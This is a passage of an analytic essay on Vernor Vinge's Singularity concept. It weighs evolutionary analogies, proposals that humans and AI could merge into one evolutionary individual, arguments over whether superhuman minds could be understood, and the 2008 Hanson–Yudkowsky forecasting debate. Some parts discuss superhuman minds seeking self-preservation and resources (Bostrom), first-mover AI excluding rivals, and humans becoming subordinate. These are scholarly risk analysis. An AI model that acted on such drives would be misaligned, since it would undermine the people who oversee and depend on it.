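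The fossil record gives mixed evidence about what happens to older forms of life when new ones appear. The Ediacaran biota largely disappeared around the start of the Cambrian, perhaps because the new animals ate or displaced them, or perhaps because the environment changed. Bacteria did very well, and Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that they still contain about 35 times as much carbon as all animals combined. Animals never competed with most bacteria for the same resources, and many bacteria now live inside animals. Vinge suggested in 1998 that superhuman minds might likewise prefer other places to live, such as the surface of a neutron star. But AI systems currently need land, electricity and water, which people need too.

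### Would the first minds block the others?

In his 2010 notes, Vinge called it a major question whether all the possible kinds of mind would appear or whether the "first-movers" would block others. The aftermath of the Cambrian suggests that first-movers might do so, because evolution has produced millions of animal species since then but hardly any new body plans.

New body plans may have stopped appearing because early animals already filled all the main ecological roles, or because animal development had become so intricate that a large change to the early embryo was nearly always fatal. The mass extinction 252 million years ago, which killed at least four-fifths of marine species, offers a partial test. If filled roles had been the only obstacle, new body plans might have followed, and none did. But the sea was still less empty than it had been before the Cambrian. Erwin, James Valentine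 and Jack Sepkoski pointed out in 1987 that the survivors still filled most of the old roles.

Both kinds of obstacle could arise with AI. The first powerful systems might take most of the available computers, electricity and customers, or engineers might build so many chips and programs around one design that any other would be too expensive to try. The Cambrian comparison may understate the danger, because a company or a superhuman mind could deliberately keep rivals out, which trilobites could not plan to do.

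But early arrivals don't always keep later ones out. Kelps, which are brown algae, evolved their large bodies hundreds of millions of years after red algae became complex. And if a single dangerous kind of mind arrived first, people might welcome competitors to it.

### Bacteria and corporations as models

Vinge has compared superhuman minds to humans ruling over animals, but he proposed two gentler models of competition in *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, an essay for the 1996 British national science fiction convention.

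Bacteria came first. They can pass genes between very different types, so winners and losers both contribute to later solutions. Doctors see this exchange whenever antibiotic resistance spreads. Vinge described bacteria as a library holding some four billion years of answers. Bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen lost the Earth's open surface almost two billion years ago, but they live on in airless places, and their genes remain in the library.

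His other model was the business corporation. Companies compete and some fail, but few people die as a result, and the failed companies' knowledge often survives in other firms. Companies can also grow, shrink, merge and split up more freely than any animal can.

Vinge imagined a worldwide network of billions of minds, many of them superhuman, with shifting boundaries. Some would join to work on a very hard problem and later break up into smaller minds, perhaps of human size. Minds that lost out would still take part. He admitted that such a world would still be frightening, because it would undermine the idea of a lasting self.

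The essay makes a good case that competition need not destroy knowledge, but a less convincing one that it need not destroy the competitors. Bacteria that lack resistance die when they meet an antibiotic, even if their other genes survive elsewhere. A bankruptcy is bearable mainly because the staff are separate from the firm and can leave when it closes. A mind that had merged into a larger one might be unable to leave if the larger mind failed.

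In 2010 Vinge asked what the unit of natural selection would be in the new era, and he thought the answer might matter more than anything else for long-term optimism. A person whose idea loses can adopt a better one, but if selection acts on whole minds, the losing mind may disappear.

### Could humans and AI become one organism?

In a 2025 opinion piece for *PNAS*, the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg proposed an answer to that question, arguing that humans and AI could come to form a single evolutionary individual. Their main precedent, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?*, is the merger that produced the complex cell. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Bownds (2025) takes them to suggest that competition between cultures could turn into faster competition between combinations of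 culture and AI.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of Evans's co-authors on the social account of intelligence, argues more broadly in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) that mergers have driven much of the growth in life's complexity. One piece of evidence is a simulation in which a computer repeatedly joined pairs of short random programs, ran them and separated them again. After millions of these runs, programs that copied themselves appeared and took over. This shows that self-copying programs can arise without a designer, at least where the programming language contains instructions for copying. He also regards people and their technology as partners in a merger that is already under way, with AI as its next stage, but the simulation doesn't show that humans and AI are merging.

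To form a new organism, a human and an AI would have to reproduce together, and present AI systems don't reproduce in the biological sense. Companies copy them and replace them with improved versions. Rainey (2026) accepts this in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* and compares retraining to Lamarckian inheritance, in which organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives. AI of this kind could change which people have children, but it would not form a new organism with them. But programs that copied themselves and varied could become partners as microbes did.

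AI could also acquire a line of descent through its users. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, imagines a law requiring that every child receive a device containing a copy of what the parents' AI has learned. Pairings of family and AI would then vary and pass on their combined traits, and natural selection could act on them.

Rainey uses an experiment on red and green bacteria to illustrate how outside rules can hold partners together. His laboratory kept 60 mixed communities in separate wells. Every 48 hours it discarded half of them and used each of the others to start two new ones. When it kept communities at random, the green bacteria outgrew the red and had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When it kept the communities closest to an equal mixture, both colours survived. Rainey expects that under such a rule the partners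 would eventually evolve ways to stay together without it.

He calls a human–AI transition "imminently realizable". Perhaps the rule could be introduced soon, but human generations are slow. Yudkowsky calculated that a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage would take 875 generations to spread, which is about 22,000 years for people. A trait with a 30 per cent advantage would still need some 2,000 years. AI companies replace their models every few months, so the parents' AI would be obsolete before the child grew up. Families could also copy a better system from their neighbours, and then the family line would no longer matter.

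Firms might make this transition sooner. Rainey suggests that a company could store its routines, records and training methods in an AI system, copy the system to a new site and recruit new people there. The new firm would resemble its parent, and markets would select between such lines of firms within years. Schönfeldt develops a similar idea in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*. This seems the most plausible version of the transition, because franchise chains already do something like it with printed manuals. It also resembles Vinge's corporations, except that here the staff are parts of the competing unit.

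Humans and AI have no kinship to limit conflict between them. Mitochondria cooperate with their host cells because they pass only from parent to child, but one company's AI serves millions of unrelated people, and its success depends on sales rather than on how many children its users have. West and colleagues expect more conflict when partners can move between hosts in this way. The remaining way to limit conflict is through sanctions. Bean plants give less food to root bacteria that supply less nitrogen, and people can similarly cancel a subscription, sue a company or pass a law. Sanctions can sustain cooperation for a very long time without merging the partners into one organism, as they have with beans, which can still grow without the bacteria.

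Even a true human–AI organism might not be a superhuman mind. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) treats what would make such a combination a single thinker as a separate question. So the transition that Rainey and Hochberg describe could happen without a Singularity in Vinge's sense.

People would also not necessarily be in charge of such a transition just because they started it. When two microbes merged to form the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the whole cell, and the other became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, essential but subordinate. In his example of the firm, people would keep their jobs to the extent that they complied with the AI's routines. That could happen within a few years, long before natural selection had made them part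 of a larger organism.

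## Whether such a change can be explained in advance

Vinge's second premise was that nobody can explain the world after the Singularity to present-day humans, and his third was that this makes the Singularity a different kind of event from the printing press. He illustrated both with Mark Twain in a *Wired* interview, reprinted in the blog post *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge* (2012). Vinge said that if a time machine brought Twain to the twenty-first century, someone could explain our world to him and he would catch up in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish.

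Twain is an easy case. He had a telephone in his house by the late 1870s and lost a fortune on a typesetting machine. In 1898 he published a story about a device that let people see and talk to each other across the world. He would have quickly understood what a smartphone does and how it has changed people's lives. He would not have learned in two days why a transistor works, but most smartphone owners don't know that either.

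Vinge's test for Twain is therefore lenient, since Twain passes if he understands what our machines do and their consequences. The same test should apply to superhuman minds. People would pass if they understood what the minds do and what this means for everyone else, even if they couldn't follow the minds' reasoning.

In *From fish out of water to new insights on navigation mechanisms in animals* (2022), Shachar Givon and colleagues describe training six goldfish to drive a water tank on wheels across a room to a target, where they got food. So a goldfish can learn what a machine does for it. But it has to learn by trying the machine out, because it can't understand an explanation. Explaining a change in advance requires a listener who has language, as humans do.

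In the same interview, Vinge compared the Singularity to a black hole, which lets out only a few types of information. This comparison is milder than the goldfish one. Although physicists can't see inside a black hole, they can work out its mass and spin from outside and use them to predict how it will affect everything nearby.

### The exchange of 1998

For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and a two-week discussion open to anyone followed on the email list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group. Vinge noted in his reply that most sceptics doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human. The most common complaint among Hanson's commenters, however, was about Vinge's claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

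Hanson's comment rejected the idea of a single scale of intelligence on which nobody can understand anyone much higher up. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand people because it seems incapable of abstract thought about anything, whereas humans have general language, which can express a huge range of claims. Even a very stupid computer, he said, can take in almost anything if someone spells it out in enough detail. Describing the new minds might require concepts that nobody has yet, but Hanson saw little reason to think that people could not learn or develop them. In an earlier message, *Incomprehensible Minds*, Hanson (1998) wrote that if people were like ants compared with a superintelligence, the sciences of mind must have failed terribly, but they have already found many useful concepts for describing minds.

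This is a good argument against the goldfish comparison, but it doesn't quite refute Vinge. Even if it identifies something that humans have and goldfish lack, it can't rule out that superhuman minds would have some further ability, which we might be as unable to guess at as a goldfish would be to guess at language.

Hanson also disliked the image in Vinge's 1993 essay of science fiction writers feeling "an opaque wall across the future". He saw a fog that thickens with distance, as it always has. Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, which Vinge admired, fits Hanson's image better. It follows events from the 2010s to the 2070s, and according to Vinge, Stross said that by the time the story reached the 2070s, he was no longer seriously claiming that the future would be as he described.

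The software developer Hal Finney argued in the email discussion that humans might predict simple things about superhuman minds without being able to follow their thoughts, much as insects do with humans (Finney, Hanson and colleagues 1998). Insects probably understand nothing, he wrote, but their instincts contain a rough model of the world that works quite well on humans. Butterflies avoid people as they avoid other large animals, and lice, fleas and cockroaches live off people very successfully.

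The insects had an advantage because their ancestors had dealt with large animals for millions of years. The moa of New Zealand had not met anything like a human hunter, and their instincts failed them. People have no experience of superhuman minds either, so they would have to work out by reasoning the kind of responses that cockroaches evolved.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three claims that often go together under the name "singularity": that progress will become extremely fast, that superhuman minds will appear, and that what follows is unpredictable. The first two could be true and the third false. Bostrom considered the third very strong, because it means that people don't know what will come afterwards and can't find out beforehand. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well.

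Bostrom then predicted that superhuman minds would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If many independent minds competed, he expected economics to explain part of what they did. People would also create these minds, or become them, and so could influence their goals. Very powerful minds would reshape the world to suit their goals, so someone who knew those goals could predict roughly how the world would end up. Bostrom thought there might be fairly few plausible goals.

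Bostrom pointed out limits to this kind of prediction. Even if people knew that the new minds wanted as much pleasure in the universe as possible, they might be unable to calculate which arrangement of matter would produce it or to imagine what it would feel like. The prediction also assumes that the builders give the minds the goals they intend. Bostrom admitted that a serious mistake could produce unintended goals, and then nobody could predict the future from the builders' wishes.

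His later paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) makes the forecast depend less on the builders. A mind can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays in existence, keeps the same goal and acquires more resources. People can therefore expect a superhuman mind to seek these things even if they don't know its final goal. They learn rather little from this forecast about the world afterwards, but they would badly want to know what it does predict, and a person in 1440 could have understood it.

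### What Vinge conceded

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a mind with human-level cognition could understand higher minds at least in general terms, though perhaps slowly. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he acknowledged that several of his reasons assumed things about superhuman minds, particularly that they would resemble distributed systems, in which many computers share the work.

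His message of 19 September gives an idea of what he meant. Vinge imagined a distributed system, where processes come and go as the work requires, with some processes as capable as a person. He found it hard to say what would count as one lasting self in such a system. A listener might follow each part of the description and still have no idea what it would be like to live that way. The same problem arises with bats, since nobody knows what it is like to be one, but biologists can still predict where they will feed.

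Vinge also described a superhuman mind that he could imagine fairly easily. Most of what happens in a human brain is unconscious, including much creative work. A superhuman mind might have a self-aware part no deeper than a person's, which made decisions based on enormous unconscious processing. From outside, it would seem like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. He wrote that over the previous five or ten years he had found this more level-headed view increasingly plausible.

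Vinge still firmly defended a milder claim, that superhuman minds would bring kinds of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity – Clarifying Timing Claims*, found it hard to object much to this and thought the real disagreement was about timing. Most thoughtful people, he argued, would grant that if humanity's descendants survive and improve their technology for another billion years, we may find it very hard to envision what they become. Vinge expected a change of that size within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

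Hanson's point weakens the third premise. If the world after the Singularity is hard to understand because so much will have changed, then enough centuries of ordinary invention would produce a world just as hard to understand. The Singularity would then differ from the printing press in how fast the change happened. Vinge replied that the human mind was flexible enough to accommodate past changes, but that this one would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. His reply restates his view without giving a new reason for it.

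Vinge kept the stronger wording. In the notes for his 2007 talk, he wrote that the Singularity makes long-term thinking impractical almost by definition. Hanson had complained in 1998 that the word "unknowable" had this effect on people. Vinge had replied that he liked to speculate anyway, and that in a soft takeoff doing so would be "a matter of life and death".

### Deutsch on the reach of explanation

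A more ambitious reply to Vinge comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple imaginary machine that can do any calculation another computer can, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow the same rules by hand. Sullivan (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, concluded that whatever the future brings will very likely be explainable to us, because people "can play universal Turing machine". His one exception was running out of memory.

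The physicist David Deutsch made a similar argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He was answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. If Rees meant that human brains are too slow or have too little memory, Deutsch replied, people can use computers to help them, as they have long used pencil and paper. If Rees meant that humans lack some other quality that understanding requires, Deutsch thought this amounted to saying that part of the world has no explanation, which he considered an appeal to the supernatural.

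Deutsch thinks the ability to explain is all or nothing. A pocket calculator can do only certain sums, but a computer that can run any program can be surpassed only in speed and memory. He thinks humans are similarly "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can. If so, no mind could surpass ours in the way ours surpasses a goldfish's.

The objection from time is that some explanations would take too long to read. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day, from birth to the age of 80, would read about 7 billion words. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to prove that if the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 are split into two groups, at least one group must contain three numbers a, b and c for which a² + b² = c². The proof took up about 200 terabytes. At six characters a word, reading it would take nearly 5,000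 such lifetimes. Sullivan mentioned in the 1998 discussion that supposedly no one person fully understands a Boeing 747. A group can likewise divide a long explanation among its members, but somebody still has to put the parts together.

Running a program is also different from understanding it. In his 1980 "Chinese room" argument, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing what any of the symbols mean. A clerk who worked through a superhuman mind's program by hand could likewise produce its answers and learn nothing from them. Deutsch can reply that he means explanations, not programs, and that a good explanation leaves out most of the steps. This is often true, but nobody has found a short explanation for Heule's result, that the split becomes impossible at 7,825, even though the result itself takes only one sentence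 to state.

A third objection is that human minds are not universal. Colin McGinn, another philosopher, argued in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that for every kind of mind there are some concepts it can't form. A monkey can grasp things that a rat can't, and people may be unable to form the concepts that would explain consciousness. Daniel Dennett answered in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that the monkey can't understand the questions either, whereas humans can at least ask them. This is a reasonable reply about consciousness, which people have puzzled over for centuries, but it doesn't help with questions that no human has thought of.

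Turing's result is a theorem, but Deutsch's extension of it from calculation to understanding is a conjecture. The conjecture may well be right, but Vinge's second premise might still hold, because Deutsch counts the computer as part of the explainer's equipment, while Vinge was talking about people as they are now. Vinge granted that people who became more intelligent along the way might understand the world afterwards. Someone using a pencil is plainly still human, but someone who relied on a device for half of their thinking might not be, and it is hard to say where between the two a person would stop being the kind Vinge meant.

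### Predicting the winner without the moves

Twain could have passed Vinge's test without knowing how a transistor works, because he only needed to know the results. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky described how someone can predict results without understanding how a better mind reaches them. He imagined Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky could not predict Kasparov's moves, since anyone who always could would play as well as Kasparov, but he could predict that Kasparov would probably win.

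Chess ratings express this in a formula. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the expected score of the stronger player, with a draw counted as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent, and one rated 800 points above should score about 99 per cent. As the gap grows, the weaker player finds it harder to predict the stronger player's next move but easier to predict the result. Bostrom similarly forecasts that people may not know how a superhuman mind will get what it wants, but can expect it to succeed.

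The comparison with chess makes prediction look easier than it would be. Everyone knows what a chess player is trying to do, and the rules limit both players' moves. A superhuman mind might have a goal nobody had identified, and it could use methods nobody had thought of. Skill also matters more in some activities than in others. A superhuman player of noughts and crosses will only draw against a careful child. So to predict that the better mind would win, people would need to know its goal and whether greater intelligence would help much in that situation.

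An outline like this would still be useful in advance. Telling a chess novice "you will lose, though I can't say how" gives him a true warning that he can understand, and it may persuade him not to bet on the game.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess also offers a way to test whether people can learn ideas from a superhuman player. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), by Lisa Schut and colleagues, describes an attempt to extract ideas from AlphaZero that human players do not already have.

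The team searched the numbers inside AlphaZero's neural network, as it considered a position, for patterns that separated its preferred line of play from worse lines it had examined. Each pattern was a candidate idea, which had to be both new and teachable. An idea counted as new if it was harder to express in terms of human games than in terms of AlphaZero's own. To test whether it was teachable, the team trained a weaker version of the program on positions that illustrated the idea, then checked whether it chose better moves in other positions of the same type.

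Four of the world's leading grandmasters then took part in a study. They first tried to solve puzzles based on the ideas without help, then saw the moves AlphaZero would have played in those positions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. All four did better on the new puzzles, though by very different amounts: from 0 to 42 per cent correct, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42, and from 38 to 44. Nobody explained the ideas in words, so the grandmasters had to work them out from the moves.

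Each grandmaster had only about a dozen puzzles at each stage, so the smallest improvement amounts to one extra puzzle. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the puzzles. The teachability filter matters more for Vinge's argument, because the team discarded any idea that a weaker program could not learn, and this may have removed exactly those ideas that people could not learn either. The study suggests that humans can learn some superhuman ideas, but it could not have shown that they can learn all of them.

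Evidence from the board game Go covers far more people. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong program to judge 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat one of the best human players in 2016. Players also made more moves that nobody had previously played in the same position. Some players may have memorised the programs' recommendations, but the new moves often differed from those recommendations.

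Grandmasters and Go professionals have learned some of the ideas but still lose to the programs. They are far better placed than the goldfish, but they have learned much less than Twain's two days would suggest, given that they have devoted their lives to one game with fixed rules.

### Checking a result without understanding it

Mathematicians can now be sure of a result they may not understand. In October 2026 OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A small program within Lean does the checking, and people have examined it closely. If it accepts a proof, the conclusion almost certainly follows, whoever or whatever wrote it. OpenAI said the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, according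 to The Next Web's article *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

Checking a proof in this way requires much less than understanding it. A mathematician has to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, to make sure they mean what they should, but she can leave thousands of lines of proof to the computer. She would then know that the theorem is true, but might not know why.

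Checking a proof can also help people understand it. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for volunteers to check in Lean a difficult proof of his that he did not fully trust. They finished in 2022, and Scholze said the project had helped him see more clearly what made the proof work. But people wrote that Lean proof and had to understand each piece to write it, whereas nobody has to understand a proof that a machine writes.

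Humans would also be better placed than Vinge's comparison implies because, unlike a goldfish, they can check some claims. They could ask a superhuman mind for results in a form that a simple program can verify, such as a proof written in Lean. This only works for claims that someone can state exactly, and no one knows how to do that for a claim like "life will be better for most people afterwards".

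### Popper's argument and the invention of the wheel

Some philosophers have argued that nobody can foresee even ordinary inventions. Karl Popper gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against the idea that history follows laws that let people predict its course. The growth of knowledge strongly affects human history, he argued, but nobody can predict future discoveries by scientific methods, because someone who could say today what they will know tomorrow would already know it. So nobody can predict the course of history to the extent that it depends on new knowledge. Popper still accepted some social forecasts, such as an economist's prediction of what will happen under given conditions.

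Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument in *After Virtue* (1981) with a conversation in the Old Stone Age. One person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, spokes and hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it.

The story shows that a change can be easy to explain even if it was impossible to predict. The listener easily understands what a wheel is, but nobody could have predicted the wheel in any detail before someone had thought of it. Contemporaries of the printing press likewise mostly failed to foresee its consequences. If unpredictability made the Singularity different in kind, then the wheel and the press would be different in kind too. Vinge avoided this problem by asking what someone who already knew the future could explain.

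But avoiding the problem made his test harder to apply, because we have neither a time machine nor a superhuman mind to do the explaining. People today who fail to describe the world after the Singularity may be in the same position as people before the wheel was invented. Stross may have lost confidence in his description of the 2070s because he was a human trying to understand something superhuman, or because he was a novelist writing about discoveries that nobody had made. His failure would look the same either way, so writers running out of ideas is poor evidence for Vinge's second premise.

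Whether a change can be explained also depends as much on the listener as on the event. *Homo erectus* could not have understood what fire would do to its descendants, and a two-year-old can't understand a mortgage. Among human adults, the main difference is how long the explanation takes. Vinge estimates that Twain would have needed a few days to understand the modern world. Ishi, who came to San Francisco from the hills, took a few years. A superhuman world that took someone 30 years to understand would still differ from ours only in degree. If it took 300 years, no individual could understand it in a lifetime, and the difference would seem like one of kind to anyone who tried, though Deutsch would still call it a matter of speed.

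The third premise therefore needs more support than Vinge gave it. The acquisition of language was a real break, and it explains why Twain could understand our world and a goldfish could not. For the Singularity to be beyond human understanding in a way that printing was not, there would have to be a second break of that size between humans and superhuman minds. Chess and Go have shown no sign of one so far, but each of those programs surpasses people at a single game, so the evidence can't exclude such a break for minds that surpass people at everything. Vinge's milder claim, that the world will be less understandable than after earlier changes, seems likely, but it describes only a difference of degree from those changes.

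Vinge also treats the Singularity as different in kind because people would no longer be the most intelligent creatures. This reason doesn't depend on whether anyone could explain the change in advance. Gutenberg's neighbours would easily have understood a visitor who told them that machines would one day be cleverer than any person and might decide what happened to people, even if they didn't believe it.

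## How to choose between the comparisons

Vinge chose between past events mainly by asking whether anyone could have explained them beforehand. The events also differ in other ways. In the table below, "inventor" means whatever produces new designs, either people or natural selection.

| Change | Did a new kind of inventor take over? | How long it took | How often it happened independently | What became of those outside it | Could they have understood it? |
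|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multicellular bodies | No | About a billion years from simple chains of cells to large animals | At least 25 times, though only six groups evolved complex bodies | Single cells still thrive | No |
| Cambrian explosion | No | 20 to 25 million years | Once | Most Ediacaran life disappeared, but bacteria did well | No |
| Rise of humans | Yes | Six or seven million years | Once, though related species came close | Many large animals died out | No |
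| Fire | Perhaps, if cooking enlarged the brain | At least 670,000 years from using fire to making it | Unknown | Unknown | Probably not |
| Farming | No | More than 1,000 years to domesticate wheat, and thousands to spread | At least six times | Farmers replaced many foragers, while others took up farming | Yes |
| Cities | No | Thousands of years | Several times | Some came under the cities' rule and others stayed free | Yes |
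| Printing | No | 50 years to reach about 200 cities | Perhaps twice, in China and Europe | Cities without presses grew more slowly | Yes |
| Industry | No | One or two centuries | Once | Most regions outside Western Europe fell behind | Yes |

Only the rise of humans clearly brought a new kind of inventor. Natural selection produced the first bodies and the animals of the Cambrian, and it worked in much the same way afterwards. An intelligence explosion would by definition change the inventor, as the rise of humans did and fire perhaps did.

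The durations get shorter towards the present, but they don't all measure the same thing. The 50 years given for printing is how long the press took to spread. Some of its effects took far longer, so printing's rank by speed depends on whether one counts the spread or the effects.

Farming, cities and simple bodies arose several times, which suggests that they follow fairly reliably once conditions are right. Humans and industry arose only once, but that doesn't prove that either was a lucky accident, because the first arrival can hinder a second. No other ape could found a civilisation now without encountering people, and no country could industrialise independently once Britain had shown how.

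Outsiders seem to have done worst where they needed the same land or food as the newcomers. Their ability to understand the change had little to do with how they fared. Denmark's foragers could have understood farming but still lost out to it, and bacteria flourished without understanding anything.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

In 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog about how useful such a record is. Hanson began in June with *Outside View of Singularity*. He thought people rely too much on the inside view and forget how quickly errors build up when they reason about details. He preferred to forecast from his list of past growth modes, from which he estimated that the next one would have a doubling time of a week to a month.

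He also used the list to forecast who would gain. With each new growth mode, early adopters had gained less over their rivals than in the mode before, and he suggested three reasons. The economy now doubles within fewer generations, so a head start has fewer generations to take effect. Information spreads more easily, so latecomers can copy a new idea instead of dying out. Regions also depend on one another more. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little over the rest of Western Europe, though Western Europe gained a lot over everyone else. Hanson concluded that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality, not one AI in a basement taking over the world.

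In November, Yudkowsky (2008) replied in *The Weak Inside View* that the right method depends on the problem. Engineers could plot the path of the first Moon rocket before its launch because they could predict each part exactly. For a project similar to many earlier ones, past results are a better guide than anyone's plan. But where the underlying causes have changed, he thought forecasters could only reason about the new causes and draw rough conclusions when the arguments strongly favored one side.

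Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers kept it going, and their brains all ran at the same speed. He expected progress to speed up if minds a million times faster replaced them, though he would not say by how much.

When Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series of growth modes did not continue, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half, so he was not dogmatic about his trend. They disagreed much more about whether a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. In *Setting the Stage*, Hanson gave this less than a 1 per cent chance and estimated that Yudkowsky gave it more than 10 per cent.

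Yudkowsky argued that whatever drove past improvement had itself stayed mostly the same. Natural selection produced cats, but cats did not change how natural selection works. There were rare exceptions, such as the evolution of sex, which gave natural selection new combinations of genes to work on. Scientists build on earlier science, but with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its own program would have no such fixed part, so Yudkowsky thought a graph of past growth could not show how fast the AI would improve.

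He added that a forecast should depend on what the next big invention is. If it were a series of drugs that each added five points to people's IQ, he could believe in an economy that doubled about every seven years. For an AI that improved itself, he thought a doubling time of one month might be far too long. Hanson answered that his figure covered whatever the next innovation was, which might not be self-improving AI.

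Hanson then tested Yudkowsky's theory against history. He reasoned that if changes to the inventor matter most, the largest speed-ups should coincide with the start of natural selection and of human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. He listed five prominent steps in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago. None of them belonged in the theory's top rank, and perhaps two belonged in its second. The arrivals of humans, farming and industry had sped up growth by similar factors, although the theory seemed to rank humans far above the other two. Hanson also doubted that writing had caused farming, because few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers. Writing actually came some 6,000 years after farming, not at roughly the same time as he thought, which strengthens his point.

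Yudkowsky said that Hanson was reading too much into his theory, and admitted that he had not thought to count farming as a major innovation. Hanson asked why anyone should expect the next change to the inventor to cause a speed-up if earlier changes had not. Yudkowsky later answered that growth in numbers is a poor measure of improvement in design. If a new kind of wolf is 20 per cent better at hunting but uses 10 per cent more energy, it will replace the old kind, but the same supply of rabbits will then feed fewer wolves. This explains why evidence for his theory might be hard to find, but it is not evidence that the theory is right.

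Hanson also distrusted Yudkowsky's concepts because nobody else had tested them. In *Test Near, Apply Far*, he argued that new theories are easy to make up, so people should first test them on familiar cases. An astronomer who uses a new kind of matter to explain the vast empty regions of space should look for some of it nearby. Economists had spent decades testing their ideas about growth on familiar cases.

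Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have forecast the arrival of human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson replied that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. He conceded a good deal here, because people forecasting superhuman minds may also lack enough evidence. Yudkowsky also pointed out that machine workers in Hanson's own economic model become cheaper over time but never faster than people, which is not a well-tested description of them.

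Neither man's expectations about how AI would arrive have held up well so far. Hanson thought brain emulations would probably come before hand-coded AI. Yudkowsky wrote in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* that expecting a neural network to think was like building a computer in the shape of a little person and hoping it would walk. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and nobody has emulated a human brain. Yudkowsky's mistake supports Hanson's warning about the inside view, because Yudkowsky reasoned about how intelligence works and drew the wrong lesson about what to build.

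### Choosing a class to suit the conclusion

Anyone who dislikes the forecast from one reference class can usually find another. Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* gives an example of this "reference class tennis". A LessWrong user dismissed the Singularity by grouping it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had supposedly come true. Hanson instead grouped the Singularity with past speed-ups in growth.

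Both could do this because an event belongs to an enormous number of classes. An event with ten notable features belongs to 1,023 of them, one for each combination of one or more features. For most everyday forecasts, the choice of class hardly matters. One year's Christmas shopping has much the same causes as the next year's, so any sensible class gives a similar forecast. But the events in the table have very different causes, so leaving out one or two can change the forecast completely.

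In his defence, Hanson argued that the question being asked narrows the choice of comparisons. His example in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* was a hammer. Someone packing a tool kit cares about its volume and weight, while someone decorating a wall cares about its colour and texture. A mask of the same colour is therefore similar to the hammer for the decorator but not for the packer. He argued that growth economists have worked out which features matter for growth, and that humans, farming and industry are similar in those features.

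Yudkowsky (2008), in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, objected that Hanson had already made most of his argument by calling all these events "singularities". He compared two ways of predicting that hemlock will kill Socrates. We can observe that it has killed other people, or we can know how it acts on nerves and muscles. The second method would work even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock. He added that deciding which features of a hammer matter takes some understanding of causes. For example, the packer should also have considered its shape, since a thin pin ten feet long has little volume but won't fit in the kit.

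Both points seem right. The question narrows the choice of reference class, but only for people who know what causes the thing they are asking about. Hanson's list is a reasonable class for forecasting total output, but a weaker guide to whether one AI could outpace all others, because that depends on whether rivals can copy its improvements.

Yudkowsky had another way to do without a reference class. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, he argued that a forecast can sound astonishing even when it does little more than spread the odds evenly. His example, which he called naive, was that a takeoff would last either less than a week or more than a century. But such a forecast depends on the range of durations one starts with, and choosing that range is much like choosing a reference class. If the odds are spread evenly over powers of ten from a microsecond to a billion years, the span from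 a week to a century gets only about a sixth of them. If the range runs from a day to a thousand years, the same span gets two-thirds.

### One accelerating curve

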